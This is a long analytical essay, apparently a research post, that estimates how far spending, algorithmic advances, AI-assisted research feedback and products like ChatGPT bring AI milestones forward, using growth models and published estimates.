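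Neither estimate is secure. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should have left the first estimate unchanged, but the adjustment changed it completely. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. The second estimate stayed close to zero in that test but depends more heavily on a doubtful assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data.

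The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill's later work on time horizons uses an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending that gives a very different split, with only a tenth of research compute going to final training. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

The implications for hiring are very different if the increase is large. The next table shows how much total research effort rises if a laboratory hires more people but gets no more compute (or, in the second version, no more near-frontier experiments). Researchers and compute contribute equally at the starting point. The middle two columns show intermediate cases.

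| Number of researchers | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.47 times | 1.41 times | 1.33 times | No change |
| 10 times as many | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times as many | 35 times | 10 times | 2.0 times | No change |

Unless σ is very close to zero, doubling the staff raises research effort by a third to a half. The exact value of σ matters much more if the number of researchers grows a hundredfold, as it might if AI systems could do the work. The benefit of hiring 10% more people depends mainly on whether a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test. The survey in which OpenAI's researchers weighed their coding agents against compute suggests that extra AI labour could make up for some lost compute, at least for them.

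An investor can avoid much of the problem by paying for people and compute together. But if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, buying more compute may not be enough. A laboratory that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run has more powerful models, but it can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

### Scarce chips and experts

Buying more of everything also requires suppliers to produce more. If a laboratory outbids a rival for 10,000 chips, its research speeds up, but the field has no more chips than before. The direct time gained, D, is then only the difference between how far each laboratory would have brought advanced AI forward with those chips.

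When the whole field spends more, some of the money goes into higher prices. Suppose total spending on chips rises by 10%, which would bring milestones forward by 22 days if prices stayed the same. If chipmakers supply 1% more for every 1% rise in price, the price and the quantity each rise by a little under 5%, and the gain is only 11 days. If they supply 3% more for each 1%, the gain is 16 days. If supply can't rise at all, the sellers receive all of the extra money and milestones arrive no sooner.

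The same applies to researchers. A budget that doubles only because salaries have doubled pays for no extra research. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. Erdil and colleagues point out that this adjusted figure may still overstate the increase in research, because the next person a field hires may be less productive than its average researcher.

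Staff growth at the leading laboratories is also a poor guide to the supply of talent. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the laboratories' total staff grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. Those figures include people who do no research, and some of the new researchers must have come from other AI groups. Hiring a researcher from a rival adds less to the field than training a new one or recruiting someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI.

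High prices attract new supply, which should eventually end the shortages, but that supply takes years to arrive. According to Epoch AI, expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the delivery of new machines. A large power plant takes two to three years, and an entirely new chip factory takes four to five. If investors committed the money at the end of 2026, the expanded factories would be ready around the end of 2028, the power plants in 2029 and the new factories in 2031.

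The largest investments would require new chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produced the equivalent of one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. Epoch AI thinks a $300 billion investment could require tens or hundreds of millions.

Supply has nevertheless grown fast. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that puts growth in AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year, which would be impossible if new money only raised prices. We can't tell from this how much of the growth was a response to higher prices and how much suppliers had already planned. Money can sometimes shorten the wait as well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. But Epoch AI notes that there is little evidence on how much extra money it takes to save a given amount of time.

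The time gained from an investment therefore depends on when the milestone would otherwise arrive. If it is one year away, extra spending across the field will mostly raise prices and move existing chips between laboratories, whereas over six years the same spending can pay for new factories and train new researchers. If AI can do all AI research by the end of 2028, a new chip factory begun in late 2026 won't affect that date.

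### Small returns on large sums

Investment still brings AI forward after these reductions. Suppose that the field permanently doubles its spending on compute, and that half of the effect is lost to higher prices, as described above. The field then has 41% more compute, and the gain falls from 157 days to 79. If the extra experiments also did nothing to improve algorithms, the gain would fall to about 40 days, a quarter of the original figure.

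None of the four causes makes D negative without a further assumption. Duplicated work could delay progress only if λ were below zero, meaning that adding researchers slowed the field down, and Erdil and colleagues dismiss this as unrealistic. Scarcity can reduce D to zero while there is nothing more to buy. It could make D negative if badly run laboratories used their new money to take chips and researchers from better ones. This may sometimes happen, but it would have to be common enough to outweigh what the extra money achieved elsewhere.

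The conclusion also involves confusing the effect of the last dollar with the combined effect of all the dollars. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a field has to keep increasing its effort to maintain its pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. At that rate, efficiency rises tenfold in 2.1 years.

If funders freeze research inputs at their current level, β and λ are both 1, and AI systems don't make up for the missing researchers, the field adds the same amount of efficiency each year instead of tripling it. A tenfold rise then takes 8.2 years. Growth in investment therefore brings the tenfold rise forward by six years, even though each extra 1% of research raises efficiency by only 1%. If β and λ are both 0.5, their ratio is the same, but the rise takes 3.9 years with inputs frozen, so growth in investment brings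 it forward by a little under two years.

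## Whether an early advance compounds, holds or fades

An advance made this year changes where all later research starts. If a milestone is several years away, how much sooner it arrives depends on whether that head start grows, holds or shrinks in the meantime.

Conjecture expected the head start to grow. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the company argued that progress often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted the current approach. Even a small increase near the start of the exponential would then have large effects later. In the comments on the post, Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in AI. If this sum compounds at 20% a year, the field will have far more than an extra $2 billion after ten years.

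Rohin Shah, the DeepMind safety researcher whose comment proposed the two-week rule for estimating time gained, disagreed. He replied that if progress is exponential, there is no point in thinking about compounding, because the time gained is the same for every later milestone.

### A wider gap but the same number of days

Both sides' arithmetic is right. Suppose that the field's total investment is $100 billion and grows 20% a year, and that the discovery raises it to $102 billion:

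| Years after the discovery | Without it | With it | Gap in money | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $102 billion | $2 billion | 40 days |
| 5 | $249 billion | $254 billion | $5 billion | 40 days |
| 10 | $619 billion | $632 billion | $12 billion | 40 days |
| 20 | $3,834 billion | $3,910 billion | $77 billion | 40 days |

The gap in money grows sixfold in ten years, but so does the whole field, so the lead remains 2%. Ordinary growth of 20% a year always takes 40 days to add 2% (ln 1.02 / ln 1.2 = 0.109 years), so a milestone arrives 40 days early whether it requires $619 billion of investment or $3,834 billion.

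Conjecture added that the same discovery would speed up AI less if it came ten years later. An extra $2 billion would then be only 0.3% of total investment and would bring advanced AI forward by about six days. Shah asked why the discovery would attract the same $2 billion at both dates. If it makes people 2% more willing to invest whenever it comes, it would attract $12 billion in year ten and again bring advanced AI forward by 40 days.

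The "small increase" in the post's graph is actually a large early push, which is why it brings disaster much closer. Shah estimated that it equalled all the progress everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. To make a push that large, a researcher might have to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing budget. Another commenter noticed that when the higher curve reached AGI, it was about twice as high as the lower one, which means the push had roughly doubled progress.

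Conjecture answered that this was its point, because a large push can look small at the bottom of an exponential. That is a good reason not to judge early work by its absolute size. When a field spends only $1 billion in total, another $2 billion triples its spending, which would take six years at 20% annual growth. But we can avoid this mistake by measuring the push from the start in the time it gains. If we know that a push brings progress forward by 40 days, the exponential curve doesn't make that gain any larger.

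### When progress depends only on how far the field has got

If the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, an early push gains no time beyond the initial advance, even on a hyperbolic curve, where the growth rate keeps rising. A commenter who worked at OpenAI accepted Shah's point about exponentials but thought that an early push might gain extra time on a hyperbolic curve.

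Let x be the field's position, and let its speed be dx/dt = f(x). The time it takes to get from x₀ to a milestone M is

T = ∫ dx / f(x), from x₀ to M.

A push that moves the field from x₀ to x₁ removes the part of the integral between those points, which is the time the field would have taken to cover that distance without the push. The time saved doesn't depend on M, so a push worth one month brings every later milestone forward by one month. That holds whether f rises, falls or does both, as on an S-curve, so long as it stays above zero.

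Suppose capability doubles in two years, again in the next year, and again in the following six months. A push that moves the field one month ahead of where it would have been makes capability 2% higher at first. After three and a half years, capability is 20% higher because it is now rising much faster, but the field is still only one month ahead. On the flat part of an S-curve, the gap in capability closes instead, though the field is still one month ahead.

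People can therefore agree that an early lead compounds and still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. The size of the capability gap matters a great deal to a company competing with a rival, but it is different from the time gained.

### Why a lead in algorithms fades

Progress also depends on new chip factories opening and new researchers graduating, and a single discovery won't change those schedules. In the model of compute and algorithms, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on both current efficiency, A, and experimental compute, E. If E grows on a fixed schedule, a one-off lead in algorithms fades over time.

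This happens because the field will soon be able to do the same work much faster. Suppose λ is 1 and compute grows fivefold a year. A discovery that would take the field 30 days of experiments today would take six days next year, so having already made it would then save only six days.

We can get the general rule by rearranging the model's second equation:

A^(β−1) dA ∝ E^λ dt

The left side adds up to the research that each level of efficiency requires, and the right side adds up to the research done so far. A one-off discovery reduces the remaining research by a fixed amount. The lead in days is that amount divided by the field's research speed when it reaches the milestone, which is proportional to E^λ. The lead therefore shrinks at λ times the growth rate of E. With λ at 0.5 and E growing fivefold a year, that rate is 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.8 a year, so the lead halves about every ten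 months. β affects how much research each level of efficiency requires, but not how quickly the lead shrinks.

A method that makes training 10% more efficient has the same immediate value as 10% more training compute, which is about 11 days when compute grows fivefold a year. The table follows that lead for three combinations of λ and compute growth:

| Milestone's distance in the baseline | λ = 1, fivefold growth | λ = 0.5, fivefold growth | λ = 0.5, 2.2-fold growth |
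|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 11 days | 11 days | 23 days |
| 1 year | 2.2 days | 5 days | 15 days |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 2.2 days | 10 days |
| 5 years | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 3 days |

The 22 days gained from a permanent 10% rise in compute don't fade, because the extra compute is there every year. If a funder rents the field 10% more compute for only one year, the gain shrinks after the rental ends. With λ at 0.5, the better algorithms leave the field about six days ahead when the rental ends and three days ahead ten months later.

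Fading can remove nearly all of a lead, but it can't turn the lead into a delay. If the baseline caught up with the field that had the discovery, both would have the same algorithms and compute on the same date, and in the model they would advance together from then on. The discovery could make advanced AI arrive later than in the baseline only by setting off something outside the model, such as a new law or a loss of funding.

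Conjecture's historical example may be a case of an early advance fading. Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to reason step by step, was known for a few years to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Conjecture thought that the delay before everyone else heard of it had "drastically slowed down progress". One commenter replied that the technique became popular at about the time models became capable enough to use it well, so the delay had almost no effect on timelines. If the commenter is right, publishing the technique earlier would have produced a lead that hardly anyone could use.

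Conjecture also argued that chain-of-thought prompting drew in investment by making AI more impressive and more useful to customers. This could increase the time gained, because investment can raise another input, compute. If investors respond to an algorithmic advance by keeping compute permanently 10% higher than it would have been, a lead that would have faded to hours is instead about three weeks, and longer if compute also grows faster from then on.

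An advance might also change the direction of research. Conjecture believed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to large, general language models when it could have pursued symbolic methods or collections of smaller systems. If so, the early push changed f, and could have made advanced AI arrive much earlier or much later. We can't check this, because we can't observe how the field would have developed without those models.

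### AI that does AI research

AI itself is the input most closely tied to an AI advance. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can write code, run experiments and help find still better algorithms. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this feedback is strong enough to produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. They avoided the usual term, recursive self-improvement, because people apply it to everything from ordinary AI assistance to fully automated research.

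Their condition uses the total elasticity of algorithmic progress, which is the percentage by which the speed of improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs stay the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining when

(1 − β) + p × q > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, including how ideas get harder to find. In the second term, q is the percentage by which AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and p is the percentage by which research speeds up when capability rises by 1%. If the total is 1, efficiency keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. Growth slows if the total is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1.

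Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves p × q > β. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds more to research than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away. In this model, progress could keep slowing even if AI did all AI research, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

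To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and his co-authors measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The condition becomes

(λ/β) × r × 6.5 > 1

where r is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when training compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, and they assumed that efficiency has the same effect. One more point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency. With λ/β at 1, the field needs about 15% more research effort after each such improvement to maintain its percentage rate of progress. If a model that is one point better supplies that 15% itself, progress no longer needs growing outside inputs.

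Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. Recent progress can be estimated by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold benefit. If AI gave no benefit in February 2025, the estimate is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% required.

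The comparison is uncertain because the 15% threshold assumes that λ/β is 1, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. The threshold is 38% if the ratio is 0.4 and about 7% if it is 2.1. A true figure of 9% would exceed the lower threshold.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. In a note for METR, two of the researchers described the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

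A second method in the paper suggests a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues use older research to estimate that a model one point better is equivalent to having 15–30% more copies of the previous model. The benefit depends on AI's share of a laboratory's research effort, which they approximate by its share of research spending. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of the spending, one more point raises research effort by only 1.5–3%. To reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would have to account for about half of research spending on the 30% estimate, and all of it on the 15% estimate.

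No laboratory has published the share of its research compute that coding agents use. At OpenAI, that share rose 100-fold, but the increase could have been from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

The laboratories have published several other figures that we can convert to the same scale. The last column spreads each increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

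| Measurement | Reported increase | Increase per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | 2–4% |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates | 4 times | 9% |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times | 14% |
| Increase needed for self-sustaining acceleration | More than 9 times | 15% |

Even the largest of these falls just short of the threshold, and it exaggerates the change in research, because an engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. The increase also took place between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, a period that probably covers more than 16 points of progress.

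Cunningham and his co-authors consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, since people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The figure also covers only the benefit to human work. If researchers contribute about two-thirds of research effort and compute contributes the rest, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, making researchers four times as productive raises the total about 2.5-fold, or 6% per point.

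Other results show which kinds of work AI helps with. Anthropic compared its models' choices at decision points in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. In the laboratories' reports on their new models, AI also beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it had low success rates on complex debugging.

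None of these figures directly measures r. To measure it, a laboratory would have to give similar teams models of different capability and compare how much research they completed. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind and for data on AI labour spending.

Faster progress also doesn't show that an early advance compounds. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled, which is good evidence that AI is speeding up research. But progress would also speed up for a while if coding agents made researchers three times as productive and then stopped improving. Researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth would gradually return to the rate that outside inputs could support. To know whether the advance is compounding, we'd need to know whether each new point on the index still adds enough to research to offset the added difficulty of gaining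 the next.

### Why the feedback might weaken

Even if the feedback crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI will probably be much better at some parts of research than others, and the parts it can't improve will limit the overall pace. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and that AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" rather than one continuous acceleration.

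An experiment at METR gives some support to this. It compared the cost of human and AI work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. AI agents found the first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and many people had already worked on this problem. Still, the results are consistent with agents quickly using up the easy discoveries.

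A shortage of compute could also limit the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If new algorithms work only at larger scales, better research on a fixed stock of chips will eventually produce ideas that nobody can use. But progress may have followed this pattern because everyone expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods suited to that growth. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers or AI systems might find different methods.

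Finally, AI progress might accelerate only in the skills needed to improve algorithms on benchmarks. It is easy to check automatically whether an optimisation works, but not whether a research direction is promising. AI would have to both optimise algorithms and choose research directions well to do all AI research, so that milestone could remain some way off even while measured algorithmic efficiency grew very quickly.

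Forecasters disagree about how much this will matter. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system that could build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the study, since an AI system might build its successor without making effective compute grow three times as fast.

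### What crossing the threshold would do to the time gained

Even beyond the threshold, a small early push would not grow into a large change in dates. With all outside inputs fixed, the speed of progress depends only on how far the field has got, so a push that brings progress forward by one month also brings each later milestone forward by one month. The threshold affects how long it takes to reach those milestones.

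Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year, β and λ are both 1, and the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing today. The table shows how long efficiency takes to rise 100-fold, and how much sooner this happens with a one-off push or with a permanent 10% increase in research effort. A feedback strength of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and 0.6 roughly corresponds to the 9% estimate.

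| Strength of the feedback | Time for a 100-fold rise | Gain from a push worth one month | Gain from 10% more research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 years | 1 month | 8 years |
| 0.6 | 12 years | 1 month | 13 months |
| 1 | 4.2 years | 1 month | 4.6 months |
| 1.3 | 2.3 years | 1 month | 2.5 months |

Extra research effort saves less time when feedback is stronger. A 10% increase in effort shortens the wait by about an eleventh in every row, and the wait is shorter to begin with when AI is already doing much of the work.

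The largest gains would come from strengthening the feedback. Raising its strength from 0.6 to 1 brings the 100-fold rise forward by almost eight years. The time required shortens gradually as the strength passes 1, from 5.3 years at 0.9 to 3.4 years at 1.1. An investment might strengthen the feedback this much if it taught AI agents to do an essential part of research that they can't yet do. But if another laboratory would have managed it three months later, the investment brings the rise forward by only about three months.

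In reality outside inputs are still growing, which limits how far extra compute can bring milestones forward. If compute grows fivefold a year, permanently raising it by 10% moves its whole schedule forward by 22 days. If the algorithms and researchers also moved forward by 22 days, every milestone would arrive exactly 22 days early. Moving only the compute can't gain more than that, however strong the feedback from AI to research. The gain could exceed 22 days only if feedback increased compute further, for instance if better AI brought in revenue that paid for more chips.

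Stronger feedback can still preserve more of an early lead, because milestones arrive sooner and the lead has less time to fade. With λ at 0.5 and compute growing fivefold a year, an algorithmic lead of 11 days shrinks to about 5 hours over five years, but only to about two days over two. If AI research assistants bring a milestone from five years away to two, more of the lead may survive until then. How much survives depends on how much the growth in compute also speeds up the assistants.

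Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold in a different way, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the extra research productivity that a small gain in capability produces, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small lead in capability grows from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number.

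Burtsev's "damped" and "amplified" describe leads in capability, not changes in dates. If the benefits of each advance return immediately and the outside research effort is constant, his model has the form dx/dt = f(x). A damped lead then stays the same number of days long, but it shrinks in capability because the field is slowing down.

His examples also show that feedback can matter a great deal without crossing the threshold. He starts from a baseline in which AGI takes 24 years, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and adds feedback of different strengths:

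| Scenario | Time to AGI | How much earlier than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 years | – |
| Reproduction number always below 1 | 21.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 years | 11.1 years |
| Well above 1 for a time | 8.4 years | 15.6 years |
| Far above 1 for a time | 4.5 years | 19.5 years |

In the third row, the reproduction number has fallen back below 1 by the time AGI arrives, yet AGI still comes 11 years early. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder without direct evidence for either, so these results are illustrations, not forecasts. The last column shows the effect of the feedback as a whole, not of any particular investment.

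Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to pass through testing, training and release before it can help build the next model. With a reproduction number of 1.3, a small lead in capability can then grow at most 1.3-fold per half-year, no matter how much research a laboratory pays for. To extend its lead faster, the laboratory would have to shorten this cycle or make each improvement contribute more to the next.

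A single company's reproduction number may also understate the field's. If laboratories learn quickly from one another, an advance at one can speed up work at another, whose discoveries then help the first. Burtsev shows that the field's number can exceed 1 even when every laboratory's is below 1. Anthropic's figures alone therefore can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration across the industry, even if its own researchers gain less than 15% from each additional point.

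## How successful products draw in more investment

AI progress can also help pay for itself. A laboratory builds a better model and earns revenue by selling access to it. If the product becomes popular, it also attracts outside investors, who hope for much larger revenue later. The laboratory spends the money on compute and staff, which help it build the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is "self-evidently already occurring" at individual AI companies, and that it could speed up AI even if the wider economy hardly changed. They left it out of their estimate of whether AI progress sustains itself because economic feedback is slower than feedback within research. A laboratory can give its researchers a new coding agent as soon as it is ready, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build.

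When the investment is a single product, the time gained from the money it attracts counts toward R, because that time depends on how customers and investors respond.

### The investor wake-up

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) treated investors' response as a single event called "wake up". Davidson thought that AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while annual investment in AI was only tens of billions. He expected companies and governments to increase their spending much faster once they noticed this gap.

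In his model, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. After the wake-up:

- The people and equipment in chip research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%.
- The number of people in AI software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%.
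- World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years.
- The share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

Davidson took these rates partly from the chip industry's past growth and from the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Together, they make effective compute grow about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year after the share of chips reaches its cap. If AI did not help with research, it would take about eight years to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them.

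In June 2023, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote that Davidson's guess for the wake-up was about 2034, and called it "way too conservative". He wasn't sure that the wake-up had happened, since investment had not reached a wartime scale, and he expected it to happen gradually rather than on a single date.

Investors also seem to have moved well before the 6% threshold. Davidson inferred from AI's market size at the time, $10–100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

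Davidson's model assumes a growth rate for investment instead of deriving it from how much revenue companies reinvest or how much money an impressive demonstration attracts. He has called the model's lack of profit incentives a significant weakness. If AI companies couldn't capture much of the value they created, they might not be able to pay for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after everyone had recognized AI's potential.

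### When growth pays for more growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how research is funded. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

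Cunningham and colleagues adapt this condition to AI. It extends the earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, p × q > β:

pq/β + s(c + d) + (qs/β)(e + k) > 1

| Symbol | Percentage change that it measures |
|---|---|
| p | Speed of algorithmic research, when AI capability rises by 1% |
| q | AI capability, when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% |
| s | Output or revenue, when AI capability rises by 1% |
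| c | AI capability, when training compute rises by 1% |
| d | AI capability, when data rises by 1% |
| e | Speed of algorithmic research, when experimental compute rises by 1% |
| k | Speed of algorithmic research, when compute for running AI researchers rises by 1% |

The term pq/β is the feedback from AI to AI research. s(c + d) covers the training compute and data that come with higher revenue, and the last term covers the extra research compute. If better AI brought in no extra revenue, s would be zero and only the research loop would remain. The formula assumes that a 1% rise in revenue raises each year's purchases of compute by 1%.

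The sum is roughly 1. If each new index point adds 9% to research, as estimated earlier, pq/β is about 0.6. We assume that capability is measured by effective compute, which makes q and c both 1, and that data makes no difference. We also assume that (e + k)/β is a third, because compute provides about a third of research effort. The sum is then 0.6 + 1.33s.

OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027. If effective compute grows about 17-fold a year (fivefold from compute and 3.5-fold from algorithms), s is about 0.4 and the sum is about 1.1. If higher chip prices absorb half of the extra spending, the sum falls to about 0.9. The true figure could easily be lower, because s is calculated here as if better AI brought in every new customer, including those who would have signed up anyway.

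In the NBER paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, so the result depends on the assumed pace of automation. The simulation covers what happens after AI can do all software research, so it is little help in predicting how soon AI will be able to do this.

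As with the research loop, passing the threshold wouldn't by itself make one company's product bring advanced AI forward by more days. The economic loop mainly preserves an individual advance, because a company can use the revenue from an algorithmic lead to buy more chips before the lead fades.

### What ChatGPT added

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, and could not recall a faster rise for a consumer internet application. Habryka had thought that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. After the UBS figure came out, he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

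To defend the figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to new companies, and most of the rest was spending inside firms like Google and Microsoft. He thought the annual total varied by about 50%, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount.

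Christiano had understood "investment" more narrowly than Habryka. Once he saw what Habryka was counting, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%, which he thought could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. He estimated that the release as a whole brought it forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the $10 billion by three to five because he expected much of the money to go directly towards AGI. This made it equivalent to a 6–25% increase in ordinary AI investment. He also included a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies.

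The formula for a permanent rise in compute gives an independent check. The table uses two rates of baseline growth, fivefold a year for the training compute of leading models and 3.3-fold for the total stock of AI chips:

| Increase in investment | Gain at fivefold growth | Gain at 3.3-fold growth | The person's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5% (Christiano, investment only) | 4–11 days | 6–15 days | 1–2 weeks |
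| 6–25% (with Habryka's weighting) | 13–51 days | 18–68 days | 8–16 weeks, including the small chance of a large effect |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is close to the formula's result at either growth rate. Habryka's range of 8 to 16 weeks starts just above the formula's highest figure for fivefold growth. A permanent rise in compute would have to be 28–64% to gain that much time at that growth rate.

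His weighting is plausible but depends on how much of the field was already working towards AGI. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to bring AGI forward as a dollar spent on AGI research. If all of the new money went to AGI research, a weight of three to five would be right if such research made up about 11–26% of existing investment. If only half of it did, that share would have to be about 1–9%.

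Much of the remainder has to come from the small chance of a large effect. Suppose ChatGPT most likely brought advanced AI forward by 30 days, with a one-in-ten chance of a larger effect. For the average to reach 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range, the larger effect would have to be about 19 months. A single rise in compute would have to make the field's compute permanently 12 times as large to have that effect, and one product could hardly have done that. But if ChatGPT made compute grow 6.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, a milestone ten years away would also arrive 19 months early.

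The formula leaves this possibility out because it assumes that growth returns to its old rate. It also assumes that the increase in investment is permanent. If ChatGPT had raised investment for only one year, Christiano thought the gain would be less than a week. Finally, the formula assumes that all the extra money buys extra compute. If higher chip prices absorbed half of the increase, the estimate of 4–11 days would fall to about 2–6 days.

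The people entering the field are also missing. Christiano suggested that their number might matter more than the dates, and Habryka worried most about the number of companies trying to build AGI. Newcomers could speed up research or mostly repeat others' work, so it is hard to say how many days they add.

Even if ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by several weeks, it isn't clear how much of that was due to RLHF. Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought a version trained on examples of good dialogue instead would have had a very similar effect, and another commenter thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and which he called "economically unviable", but the claim about its training rested on an outsider's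 guess.

### Spending since ChatGPT

Investment has since far exceeded the sums in that exchange. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. This was 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. They expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total.

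At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend $10 billion in less than five days. The whole field has grown, so this doesn't mean that Habryka's figure was too low. If ChatGPT permanently raised investment by 2–5%, it accounts for about $15–37 billion of the four companies' 2026 spending, and the time gained is still 4–11 days.

The spending has also grown faster than in Davidson's model, where world spending on AI compute doubles every three years after the wake-up, or grows about 26% a year. The four companies' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year since 2024. The two measures aren't the same, but most of the companies' capital spending goes on chips and data centres.

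Much of this growth would probably have happened without ChatGPT. The companies' spending grew faster in the year to the third quarter of 2026 than it had on average since 2024. By then ChatGPT was nearly four years old, later models could do far more, and customers were paying for them. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% over that year, and Microsoft's by 48%.

The growth of compute also shows no obvious jump after ChatGPT's release. Whitfill and his co-authors treat research compute as having grown at a roughly constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period. The investment that followed may still have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed.

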